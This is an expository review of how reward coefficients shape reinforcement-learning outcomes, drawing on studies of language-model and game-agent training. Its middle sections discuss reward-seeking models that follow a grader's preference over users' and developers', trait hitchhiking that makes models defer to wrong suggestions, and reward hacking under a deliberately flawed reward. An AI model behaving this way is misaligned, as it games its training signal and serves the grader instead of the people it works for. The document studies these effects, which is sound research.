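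When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small model without instruction training, was trained with each of nine methods, its accuracy rose early under eight of them and then fell while its responses became shorter and clearer. Under the weighted sum, accuracy peaked at about 50% and ended at 36%. Under the ninth method, PAMA, the model never learned the task.

Reinforcement learning can be unstable with a single objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained the model on each reward alone, with three runs per setting:

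| Reward | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 53.5% | 5.9 points | 505 |
| Clarity only | 13.4% | 34.9 points | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0% | 15.3 points | 2 |
| All three, equal coefficients | 35.9% | 14.1 points | 113 |

Accuracy fell much less when it was the only reward, so adding the other two rewards caused most of the decline under the weighted sum.

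On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the same training usually improved all three objectives. Only the weighted sum led to a clear decline, with accuracy falling 20 points from its peak as responses shrank to about 210 tokens. This is weak evidence against weighted sums, because the comparison had only one run per method. When Lu and Jiang repeated the comparison with GRPO instead of an unclipped policy-gradient method, the weighted sum led to no such decline on Qwen3.

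The difference between models is better supported, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Counting their own new method as a tenth, Lu and Jiang found a decline in 19 of 30 runs with the unclipped method and 21 of 30 with GRPO. All but one of the declines in each set were on the two Qwen2.5 models. Larger models showed the same split, with accuracy falling from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but rising from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B-Base.

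### Why accuracy fell

Lu and Jiang offer two explanations. The local one is that easy objectives come to dominate the total reward, which leaves a harder objective with a small or negative covariance. They tested this by measuring how often the covariance was negative.

The test worked best on IFEval, where a model has to follow instructions such as a required format. The helpfulness reward was a word count, capped at 150 words. Its covariance with the total reward was negative on 42% of training prompts, and helpfulness ended 4 points below its starting value, while instruction following gained 19 points. Even here the average covariance was slightly positive, so its sign alone would have predicted a small improvement in helpfulness.

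On MATH-500, accuracy fell 14 points from its peak, even though its covariance with the total reward was almost never negative. Similarly, in summarization, the share of a reference summary that the model's summary covered fell from 24% to 5%, even though this share's covariance with the total reward was negative on only 2% of prompts.

Lu and Jiang say these misses occur because the law describes only a single small step. But if the covariance stays positive, each small step should raise accuracy, so the real updates must differ from the idealized ones in other ways too. Real updates change parameters that all prompts share, so learning to be brief on one problem can alter the answers to another. The covariances also came from training problems, while the accuracies came from test problems.

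Their global explanation concerns how easily training can improve the total reward $V$. It uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla V\|^2 \geq \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable total. If $\mu$ is positive, the gradient can't vanish while the total is still far from its best. Lu and Jiang derive a value of $\mu$ that shrinks when the policy rarely produces the best response, when that response has a low total reward, or when the updates from different tokens cancel. Training may then stall at a policy that does well only on the easy objectives. Since these quantities differ between models, so might the outcome.

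This could explain the contrast between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but it is untested because calculating the necessary quantities for a modern language model takes too much compute. A large $\mu$ also wouldn't guarantee accuracy, because the total can rise while one part of it falls.

Accuracy may have fallen simply because responses became too short to fit the working. It fell most clearly where responses shrank to 100 or 200 tokens. The model trained on accuracy alone used about 500, and Qwen3-8B-Base kept about 650. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods had the highest final accuracies, at about 44%, and their responses were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method. In programming, the share of programs that passed their tests also fell, from 57% to 42%, as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19.

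### Coefficients that change during training

If the right coefficient depends on what the policy is doing, an obvious remedy is to adjust it as training goes on. Dynamic reward weighting, which Lu also helped to develop, does this using a separate gradient for each objective. Lu and Jiang's new method, COVER, uses covariances instead. It keeps a moving average $\bar c_k$ of the covariance between each reward and the weight that the update gives each response. If the average falls below a target $c_k^*$, COVER raises that reward's coefficient:

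$$\log w_k \leftarrow \log w_k + \eta_w \max(0,\; c_k^* - \bar c_k)$$

The coefficients never go down, though a term's share of the total weight falls when another coefficient rises.

Neither dynamic reward weighting nor COVER clearly beat fixed, equal coefficients on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base when Lu and Jiang averaged three runs of each. Final accuracy was 35.9% with fixed coefficients (down 14.1 points from the peak), 36.1% with dynamic reward weighting (down 13.5) and 35.3% with COVER (down 15.7).

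COVER helped only with a much higher target for accuracy:

| Target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed coefficients) | 33% | 35.8% | 14.9 points | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 35.1% | 16.5 points | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 12.8 points | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 38.3% | 11.7 points | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 10.1 points | 189 |

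The covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so the policy never reached a target of 0.20 or more, and COVER raised the accuracy coefficient at every step. In effect, COVER followed a schedule of steadily increasing coefficients. A fixed coefficient that gave accuracy 74% of the weight might have done as well, but Lu and Jiang don't report that comparison for MATH-500.

On IFEval, COVER reached 71.4% on instruction following, against 67.6% with the coefficients fixed at COVER's own averages. The COVER paper concludes that the timing of the coefficient changes matters. But equal coefficients reached 69.3% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs, so three runs are too few to establish this. Moving weight to helpfulness by hand had a much larger effect. Raising its share from 33% to 45% increased helpfulness from 71.5% to 95.4% and lowered instruction following to 62.6%, the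 kind of trade-off a designer expects from changing a coefficient.

Larger models needed a different target. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 raised average final accuracy from 30% to 45%, while a target of 0.40 made accuracy fall further from its peak than it did with fixed coefficients. On the summarization task, coverage fell by nearly half within ten steps, before COVER could have much effect, and ended no higher than with fixed coefficients. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER helps only with gradual declines, and that it protects one objective by sacrificing conciseness instead of improving both.

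### Behaviours that no reward term mentions

The covariance law applies to any measurable property of a response, including one with no reward coefficient. When Lu and Jiang rewarded only accuracy, clarity rose from 3% to 89%. When they rewarded only clarity, accuracy rose from 2% to an average of 42% between steps 20 and 40, but most of that gain later disappeared. Both rewards required an answer in the box, so learning to earn one also helped the model earn the other.

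In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this trait hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. George Price derived the equation in 1970 to describe how a trait's average changes between generations. In reinforcement learning, the population is the set of possible responses, and an update changes how common each one is.

Let $\omega(y) = q(y)/p(y)$ be the factor by which an update changes the probability of a response, and let $T(y)$ measure some trait, such as whether the response agrees with the user. The average of $\omega$ under the old policy is 1, because the new probabilities add up to 1. The average trait therefore changes by

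$$\mathbb{E}_p[\omega T] - \mathbb{E}_p[T] = \text{Cov}(\omega, T)$$

This equation is exact for an update of any size. Substituting the earlier small-step approximation, $\omega \approx 1 + \eta(S - \mathbb{E}_p[S])$, gives the covariance law. If the trait is an internal property of the network, such as the activity of some feature, an update can also change the score of the same response, which adds a term to the equation.

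To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control condition, each prompt also included another person's suggested answer, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question.

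The models then answered 512 other questions with two different wrong suggestions, to measure how often their answers changed to match. The reward function was identical throughout, but models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. In the other conditions, the suggestion had almost no effect by the end of training.

A short calculation suggests why the outcome flips. Suppose the policy copies the suggestion in a share $f$ of its responses, the suggestion is right with probability $h$, and the model's own answers are right with probability $a$. Then

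$$\text{Cov}(\text{copying}, \text{correct}) = f(1-f)(h - a)$$

Copying grows when suggestions are right more often than the model's own answers. If the model's own answers are right 30% of the time, copying grows when suggestions are right 50% of the time and shrinks when they are right 25% of the time.

Soubki and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait, with a coefficient $\lambda$. In this example, the last factor would become $h - a - \lambda$, so copying would shrink only if $\lambda$ exceeded $h - a$. With $h = 0.5$ and $a = 0.3$, a penalty of 0.1 only halves the speed at which copying grows, while 0.3 makes it shrink. If the suggestions were right 90% of the time, 0.3 would no longer be enough. A penalty on every answer that matches the suggestion would also discourage correct answers that agree with it.

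The covariances summed over the whole run matched the measured change in copying to within 0.033 in every condition. Since the equation is an identity, this mainly shows that a modest number of sampled responses is enough to estimate it. Calculating $\omega$ also requires the policy from after the update, so the equation can account for a change only after it has happened.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. When the reward is a weighted sum of terms, part of the answer follows from the covariance law, because a trait's covariance with the total reward is the sum of its covariances with each term, multiplied by that term's coefficient. A designer could use this to find out which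 term is making an unwanted trait more common before deciding which coefficient to change.

### Strategies that pay under almost any reward

Changing a coefficient would not help much if a trait scored well on every term of the reward. Reward-seeking may be such a trait, because a reward-seeking model works out what its grader will score highly and does that, whatever its users or developers want.

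To detect reward-seeking, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that described the grader as preferring one kind of behaviour and users or developers as preferring another. They then observed which preference the models followed. They applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

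The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), argues that training on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, because tracking the grader reliably scores well under almost any reward function. If that is right, reward-seeking has a positive covariance with each reward term, and therefore with every weighted sum that has positive coefficients. Changing the coefficients while keeping them positive could speed up or slow down its growth but couldn't reverse it.

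A strategy that works on every task also gains an advantage over task-specific shortcuts when training covers more tasks. Suppose there are 100 equally common tasks, each with its own shortcut, and every update multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.01. After 1,000 updates, each shortcut has been reinforced about 10 times, which raises its odds by about 10%. A strategy that works on all the tasks has been reinforced 1,000 times, which raises its odds about 21,000-fold. With only one task, both would have grown equally, and whichever was more common at the start would still lead.

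*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even when reward-seeking starts out very rare, enough variety in the training tasks can make it dominate.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Both results can be right because the models and their training differ, but the failed replication means we can't assume that reward-seeking grows in every run.

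### From one step to a whole run

The covariance at the start of training is a poor guide to where a run will end, because every update changes it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Lu and Jiang measured an average covariance of 0.057 between accuracy and the total reward while accuracy rose from 8% to 90%. The covariance then dropped to 0.009 as accuracy levelled off. Extrapolating the early rate of improvement over the remaining steps would have predicted an accuracy far above 100%. A low covariance can mean that an objective has nearly reached its limit or that other objectives are crowding it out, and the two call for different responses.

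Soubki and colleagues found the same difficulty when they followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model during 20 updates on GSM8K. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into more interpretable features. Features that correlated positively with reward before training generally became more active, and those with a negative correlation became less active, but the initial correlation did not predict the size of the change. The changes levelled off after three to five updates, while the share of correct answers continued to rise.

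Forecasting a whole run requires a rule for how the speed changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a replicator equation, another tool from evolutionary biology, in which a behaviour's growth depends on how common it is and on its average advantage. The equation predicts that total reward under GRPO rises at a speed proportional to its standard deviation within each group. This agrees with the covariance law, because the covariance of the total with itself is its variance, which GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Reward should therefore rise quickly while responses differ and level off as they become alike.

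The equation has one constant, which the developers fitted on a single run. They then used the model from before reinforcement learning to predict reward gains, and compared the predictions with the actual gains across 318 runs. They report that a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage under the reward together gave better predictions than the frequency alone, and that the equation accurately predicted how changes to the reward function suppressed misbehaviour. If this holds for other models, a designer could estimate some effects of a new reward from the starting policy's responses before training.

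## Experiments that change only the coefficients

A coefficient sweep trains a policy several times on the same task with the same algorithm, changing only the reward coefficients. Its results reflect the combined effect of all the factors that the earlier analysis treats separately, including normalization and the order in which behaviours grow, so they show what a designer would get by adjusting a coefficient. In some sweeps the learned behaviour barely changes, in some it switches suddenly, and in others it changes smoothly, as designers hope.

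### One, two and three requirements

Roy, Girgis and colleagues ran an early and unusually large sweep of coefficients in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a study of how to control video game characters. Their agent had to reach a goal in an arena while meeting up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and have energy left 99% of the time. For each requirement, the agent received a penalty on every step that broke it. They tried seven coefficients for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the main reward's scale, in every combination.

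| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many (all 7 met the requirement) |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The agent could easily watch the marker while walking to the goal because it could face one direction and move in another. The two aims barely conflicted, so every coefficient in the range was large enough to get the agent to watch the marker.

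Lava often lay in the agent's way. With a low coefficient, the reward for crossing it outweighed the penalty, and a few steps on lava in a short episode are enough to break a 1% limit. The penalties outweighed the reward for reaching the goal when the coefficient was high. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and used a discount factor of 0.9, so a goal 20 steps away was worth only about 0.12. Even at a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty for two steps on lava was larger than that, ignoring a small reward for progress.

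One successful run used coefficients of 0.1 and 2, and the other used 0.25 and 1. All their neighbours on the grid failed. The grid values were roughly a factor of two apart, so other good combinations may have fallen between them. Each combination was also trained only once, so the two successes may have been partly luck.

If the energy requirement had been as easy to meet as the marker requirement, the two successful pairs should have worked with several energy coefficients, but they worked with none. An agent whose coefficients adjusted during training met all three requirements and two more, so the three could be met together. However, that agent trained for 10 million steps and the agents in the grid trained for 3 million, so some of the 343 might have met all three with longer training.

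### A penalty that works like a switch

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* covers three tasks in SafeLife, a game where agents move among patterns of living cells and can accidentally damage them. Its sweeps varied the coefficient on a penalty for these side effects.

When the task was to remove patterns, the exact penalty coefficient hardly mattered as long as it was small. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and at slightly higher coefficients side effects fell to nearly zero because the agent gave up on the task. At coefficients between those two drops, agents performed worse without being any safer. These policies can't be optimal for any positive coefficient, because an agent trained with a smaller penalty did better on the task and no worse on safety. Training must have failed to find the best policy at those coefficients, so the reward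 alone doesn't explain why no agent learned a compromise between performance and safety.

In a navigation task, larger penalties did reduce side effects, but not to the level the designers wanted. The agents could have walked through robust yellow patterns and avoided fragile green ones, but none reliably learned to do so at any coefficient. In a third task, which involved creating patterns, every agent in the sweep scored worse than one that did nothing.

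### Four length coefficients on a reasoning model

In the running example, cutting the length coefficient under GRPO barely changed how often the model went over the limit until the coefficient reached 0.25. The full AIME results that Liu and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1-7B also cover accuracy and GDPO:

| Length coefficient | Accuracy, GRPO | Over limit, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over limit, GDPO |
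|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Lowering the coefficient to 0.75 or 0.5 had almost as little effect under GDPO, raising the over-limit rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model answered each of the 30 test problems 16 times, so 1.3 points is about six of 480 responses. Even at 0.25, at least 95% of responses stayed within the limit under both methods.

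Accuracy under GRPO rose each time the coefficient fell, by 3.1 points in total. The coefficient may therefore have had some effect that could not appear in the over-limit rate, which was already close to zero. But with 480 responses, sampling error alone can be about 2 points for each accuracy figure, and the sweep includes no repeated training runs.

The grid was also narrow. Its highest coefficient was four times its lowest, compared with a hundred times in the arena experiment, and the over-limit rate stayed near zero at every value. The rate may rise much further somewhere between 0.25 and 0, but runs at values such as 0.1 and 0.01 would be needed to tell whether it rises gradually or suddenly. A sudden rise is plausible because GRPO's normalization cancels the length coefficient when every response in a group is correct. The form of the reward also mattered. When Liu and colleagues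 gave the length reward only to correct responses, lowering its coefficient raised the over-limit rate steadily.

### When a small coefficient only delays the collapse

Reducing the weight on a flawed reward does not always make it harmless. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO and added a deliberately flawed reward for any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the flawed reward on Qwen3-1.7B. Smaller weights delayed the effect, but at every weight the model eventually gave negative answers almost every time, and its accuracy fell to 2% or 3%, compared with 31% when correctness was the only reward.

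On the larger Qwen3-4B, weighting the extra reward at 0.1 and correctness at 0.9 was safe. Only 4% of final answers were negative, and the model solved 62% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 63% when trained on correctness alone. But when the extra reward was for responses under 200 tokens, the same weights led the same model to give bare guesses of about nine tokens, and the success rate dropped to 21%. A coefficient that works for one reward term can fail for another, even with the same model and algorithm.

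A simplified calculation by Li, Woo and colleagues shows why no single value of the easy reward's coefficient is safe. The policy can pursue either correctness, which succeeds with probability $\rho$, or the easy reward, which always succeeds, but it can't earn both. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the policy favors correctness if the ratio of the easy reward's coefficient to the correctness coefficient is below $\rho$. With the division and $\rho = 0.3$, the ratio must be below 0.21 for one starting policy, and even 0.001 is too high for another.

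The difference comes from groups with no correct response, where the division cancels the easy reward's coefficient. A stronger model produces fewer such groups, which may be why a coefficient of 0.1 was safe for the larger model in one case. The calculation also suggests that small coefficients would work better without the division, but the only comparison that left it out used equal coefficients, so it did not test this.

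### Sweeps where the coefficient does steer

*When Rewards Disagree* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to reason about videos. Every run in its sweep started from the same checkpoint, and the reward had separate terms for format, the task and response length.

| Coefficients (format, task, length) | Accuracy score | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 62.4 | 1,180 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 63.2 | 931 |
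| 1, 1, 1 | 59.8 | 846 |

Adding the length reward shortened responses by 21% and slightly raised accuracy. The paper describes the last row as a further increase in the length coefficient relative to the task coefficient. But that row differs from the second only in having half the task coefficient, which also gives format more relative weight. Accuracy still fell, as expected, by 3.4 points.

Lu and Jiang's instruction-following experiment, in which extra weight on helpfulness produced the expected trade-off, is another clear example with a plain weighted sum.

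*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* also found that results changed smoothly with the strength of the length adjustment, but its method rescales the task reward according to length instead of adding a penalty. At a strength of 1, responses became very short and the model improved little. As the strength decreased, responses grew steadily longer, and performance improved before levelling off near the chosen setting of 0.33. An added length penalty did not behave this well in the same work, so the smoothness probably depends largely on how the method combines length with the task reward.

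Even where behaviour changes smoothly with the coefficient, the right value varies between models. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) trained models of two sizes with a length penalty on grade-school mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter model could shorten its reasoning by 90% and still answer correctly, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its responses much less. The paper warns that too high a coefficient can push the reward for a long correct answer towards zero. Accuracy then collapses once responses become too short for the model to work out the answer.

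The same change to a weight can have opposite effects under different training algorithms. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), models learned to call software tools and write the inputs in the user's language. Tripling the weight on the tokens that contain those inputs raised language consistency from 74.0 to 77.7 under GRPO. Under PPO, the same change lowered it from 71.1 to 50.8, and another measure of the tool calls fell from 45.4 to 25.9. The weight applied to particular tokens in the update, not to a whole reward term, but the result shows that a value tuned for one algorithm may be harmful in another.

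Changing coefficients can also appear to have little effect because of what is measured. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) trained a model to write medical case reports using six reward terms. Removing the reward for finding the right source and rescaling the other coefficients lowered the average score only from 71.7 to 69.8. That average covers the report's content, image placement, recognition of what was new in the case, and overall quality. It doesn't include a separate score for finding the right source, so it can't show whether the removed term helped the model do that.

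### One policy trained on several coefficients

A designer who doesn't know which coefficient users will want can train one policy on several. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) pairs different length penalties with different instructions in the prompt, such as one asking for a long response. The policy learns to associate each instruction with the behaviour its penalty favours, so the user can choose an instruction instead of retraining the model.

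This approach doesn't remove plateaus. If two penalties lead to the same behaviour, the instructions for them will too. But it makes settings easier to compare, because they all share one training run. With separately trained policies, some of the difference in behaviour between two coefficients may come from random variation between runs.

### Better trade-offs or different points on the same curve

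Even a coefficient that predictably controls the policy's behavior may not improve the trade-off between accuracy and response length. Changing it might raise accuracy at every length, or it might only move the model to another point on the same accuracy-length curve.

*DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025) compared several length penalties on DeepSeek-R1-7B while keeping the rest of the training recipe the same. The simplest penalty gave no reward to any response over the length limit. No penalty beat the others on both accuracy and length, so changing the penalty only traded one for the other. The experiment varied the form of the penalty and not its coefficient, but it would be surprising if changing the coefficient could achieve what a different penalty could not.

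Changing the training recipe did improve the tradeoff between accuracy and response length. The new recipe normalized advantages over the whole batch, allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, and skipped prompts on which all 16 responses earned the same reward. With the simplest penalty, the average AIME response shrank from 13,241 tokens to 3,230, while accuracy stayed at about 55%. Changing only the normalization improved accuracy by about 3 points at a similar length. Laser, an existing penalty, also gave better results with this recipe than in its developers' released models.

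These results suggest that when no coefficient gives an acceptable combination of accuracy and length, a designer may gain more by changing the algorithm than by trying more coefficients. Still, the video experiment shows that a length reward can sometimes improve both accuracy and length. This can happen when the model was using more tokens than it needed, or when training without the length reward had not reached the best available policy.

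### Sweeps of the KL coefficient

Researchers have asked the same question about the KL penalty for longer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained policies on smaller, imperfect models of its preferences. As training moved a policy away from its starting point, its score from the smaller model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose and then fell. A larger KL coefficient kept the policy closer to the start but did not measurably raise its score from the large model at a given distance from the start. In their experiments, increasing the coefficient had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they cautioned that this might depend on other settings.

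The KL coefficient can have plateaus too. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports that coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty, and uses 10 instead. The 10 can't be compared directly with the 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, because the effect of a KL coefficient depends on the size of the rewards.

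*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two schedules that should lead to the same policy in theory. One keeps the original reference policy but lowers the coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta/2$, then $\beta/3$, and so on in successive rounds. The other keeps the coefficient at $\beta$ but makes the current policy the new reference at the start of each round. If training reaches the optimum, each round multiplies the reference policy by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so two rounds with a reset in between give a policy proportional to

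$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}$$

This is also the best policy for the original reference with a coefficient of $\beta/2$. In practice, lowering the coefficient over time worked better than keeping it fixed, but resetting the reference worked best. According to the paper, resetting holds the policy near the good responses it has already found, while a weaker penalty lets it drift away from them. The result depended on the path of training as well as the optimum, and a designer searching only over fixed coefficients would have missed the better result.

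### The case for plain weighted sums

The strongest defence of fixed coefficients comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks and training minimizes the sum of their errors. Many specialized methods adjust the tasks' weights or gradients during training to stop one task from interfering with another. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these methods with a plain sum in which every task had equal weight. The plain sum matched or beat them in both supervised and reinforcement learning when training used standard regularization and stabilization techniques.

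In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) similarly found that specialized methods did no better than well-tuned fixed weights. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) responded in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* with a proof that fixed weights can't reach the whole Pareto front for some linear networks with too little capacity to fit every task.

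This evidence only partly applies to reward terms. Different tasks usually have different inputs, so a large enough network can often do well on all of them. Reward terms all score the same response, which can't be both long and short. The lesson about baselines still applies, because a new method can look good when it is compared with badly chosen coefficients. *When Rewards Disagree* explains that it includes a sweep because beating one fixed setting wouldn't show that its adaptive method beats fixed coefficients in general.

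### Differences between runs

Two training runs with identical coefficients can end differently because their random seeds differ, which changes the responses the policy samples and the order of the training data. Lu and Jiang's instruction-following runs had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. With that much variation, a designer would need about five runs at each of two coefficients for a 5-point difference to reach twice its standard error. A 3-point difference, about the size of the accuracy gain in the GRPO length sweep, would need about 14 runs at each.

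*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) shows how much uncertainty can remain even with repeated runs. It trained a model to add numbers with more digits than it had practised on, using a KL penalty that was weaker on tokens where the original model was unsure. An exponent controlled how quickly the penalty weakened, and each setting had nine runs. Exponents from 10 to 500 seemed slightly better than the standard penalty, but the margins of error were wide. At 10,000, performance dropped sharply enough to be clear despite the uncertainty.

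Single runs are therefore enough to detect a collapse, such as a model that starts answering in nine tokens, but not to rank settings that differ by a point or two. The best result from a large grid is also probably partly due to luck, so a designer should retrain with the same coefficients and new seeds before relying on it.

Some grids waste runs that could be used for these repeats. Only the ratios between coefficients matter under GRPO, so three reward terms leave just two independent ratios to search. If each coefficient takes seven values spaced by a constant factor, such as 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, the 343 combinations contain only 127 different sets of ratios. Without the duplicates, the same 343 runs could train most settings three times and the rest twice.

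## What practitioners report about tuning reward weights

Most designers choose a set of reward coefficients, train a policy, watch what it does and change whatever seems wrong. Few designers test a full grid of values.

### How common trial and error is

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies, and examined ten of them closely. For eight papers, the reward designers explained their process. All of them had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its coefficients or terms by hand until the policy satisfied them.

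Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found the same habit outside driving in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, where 92% of the 24 reinforcement learning experts they surveyed had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Both surveys are small and several years old, but *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) describes similar tuning in robotics, where many practical rewards are weighted sums and designers have to adjust both the terms and the coefficients.

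Published papers record little of this tuning. Only one of the ten driving papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. Designers seldom publish the coefficients they rejected, so a reader can't tell how many values they tried. Designers often change several things between attempts. When a new coefficient seems to have fixed a problem, the cause may have been a new learning rate, a longer run or luck.

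### Coefficients that suit only one algorithm

Coefficients tuned by trial and error may work only with the algorithm and settings the designer used. Booth and colleagues tested for this in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The reward has four coefficients, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

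They gave each coefficient one of nine values from −1 to 1, dropped obviously wrong combinations, and trained Q-learning agents on the remaining 5,196. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, trained again, and compared the two rankings of the reward functions. To compare algorithms, they trained agents on 107 expert-written reward functions with PPO, Q-learning and two other deep reinforcement learning methods, A2C and DDQN.

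| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 0.13 |
| PPO to DDQN | −0.04 |

The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a value of 0.07 means that the rankings agree on about 54% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. One reward function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 avoided hunger on an average of 47 steps per episode during training, compared with about 6 for agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99.

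These correlations may overstate the problem for a careful designer. Nobody would choose most of the 5,196 combinations, and if many of them score about equally badly, their order is due to chance. But the largest differences remained when Booth and colleagues trained another 1,000 agents in each setting.

They also gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to find a good reward function, algorithm and settings for the same task. Each participant tried about four reward functions. Booth and colleagues then retrained agents on all of them with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 people in this comparison, a reward function they had discarded did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant changed the coefficients from −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1 to −5, 15, 5 and 100. With DDQN, agents spent about 28 steps per episode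 without hunger under the first set and 0.2 under the second. Both the second set's much larger scale and its different ratios may have contributed to this difference.

This is a loose test of overfitting, because the final choice might still have been best for the participant's own algorithm. But it does show that coefficients can stop working when someone else reuses them with a different method.

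### Choosing coefficients by ranking states

Some of the coefficients in this study were wrong regardless of the learning algorithm. For 53% of participants, even the best policy under their final reward function failed at the task in at least one layout of the food and water.

Booth and colleagues traced many of these errors to the way people chose the numbers. Most participants (83%) asked how good each state was and gave better states higher coefficients. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these values:

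| State | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible alone. By a rough calculation, an agent that keeps drinking earns about 0.3 per step, while a successful trip to food nine steps away, the longest distance in this grid, earns about 0.13 per step. The trip earns 0.3 on each of nine steps there, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 on each of nine steps back once the agent is thirsty, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. Many trips also fail because the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food.

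The agent can stay at the water indefinitely, so a small positive coefficient for being there adds up to a large return. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit a state.

The extra coefficients weren't necessary either. Every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, yet 97% of participants added something to it. In the comparison of 107 reward functions, this reward was the best for both PPO and A2C.

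### Penalties that stop the agent from moving

Designers have a practical reason to keep some penalties lower than they would like. Knox and colleagues used nine of the published driving rewards to compare the return for a car that crashes halfway through its trip with the return for one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return.

The other two penalised crashes more, but still far too little. Suppose a completed trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a trip that ends in a crash has −50. Driving then has a higher average return than parking if the policy completes more than five trips per crash. To raise that threshold to 100,000 trips, the designer would need a crash return of −1,000,000. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving had a higher average return than parking for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk American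 drivers aged 16 and 17, by the researchers' rough estimate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety isn't the right standard.

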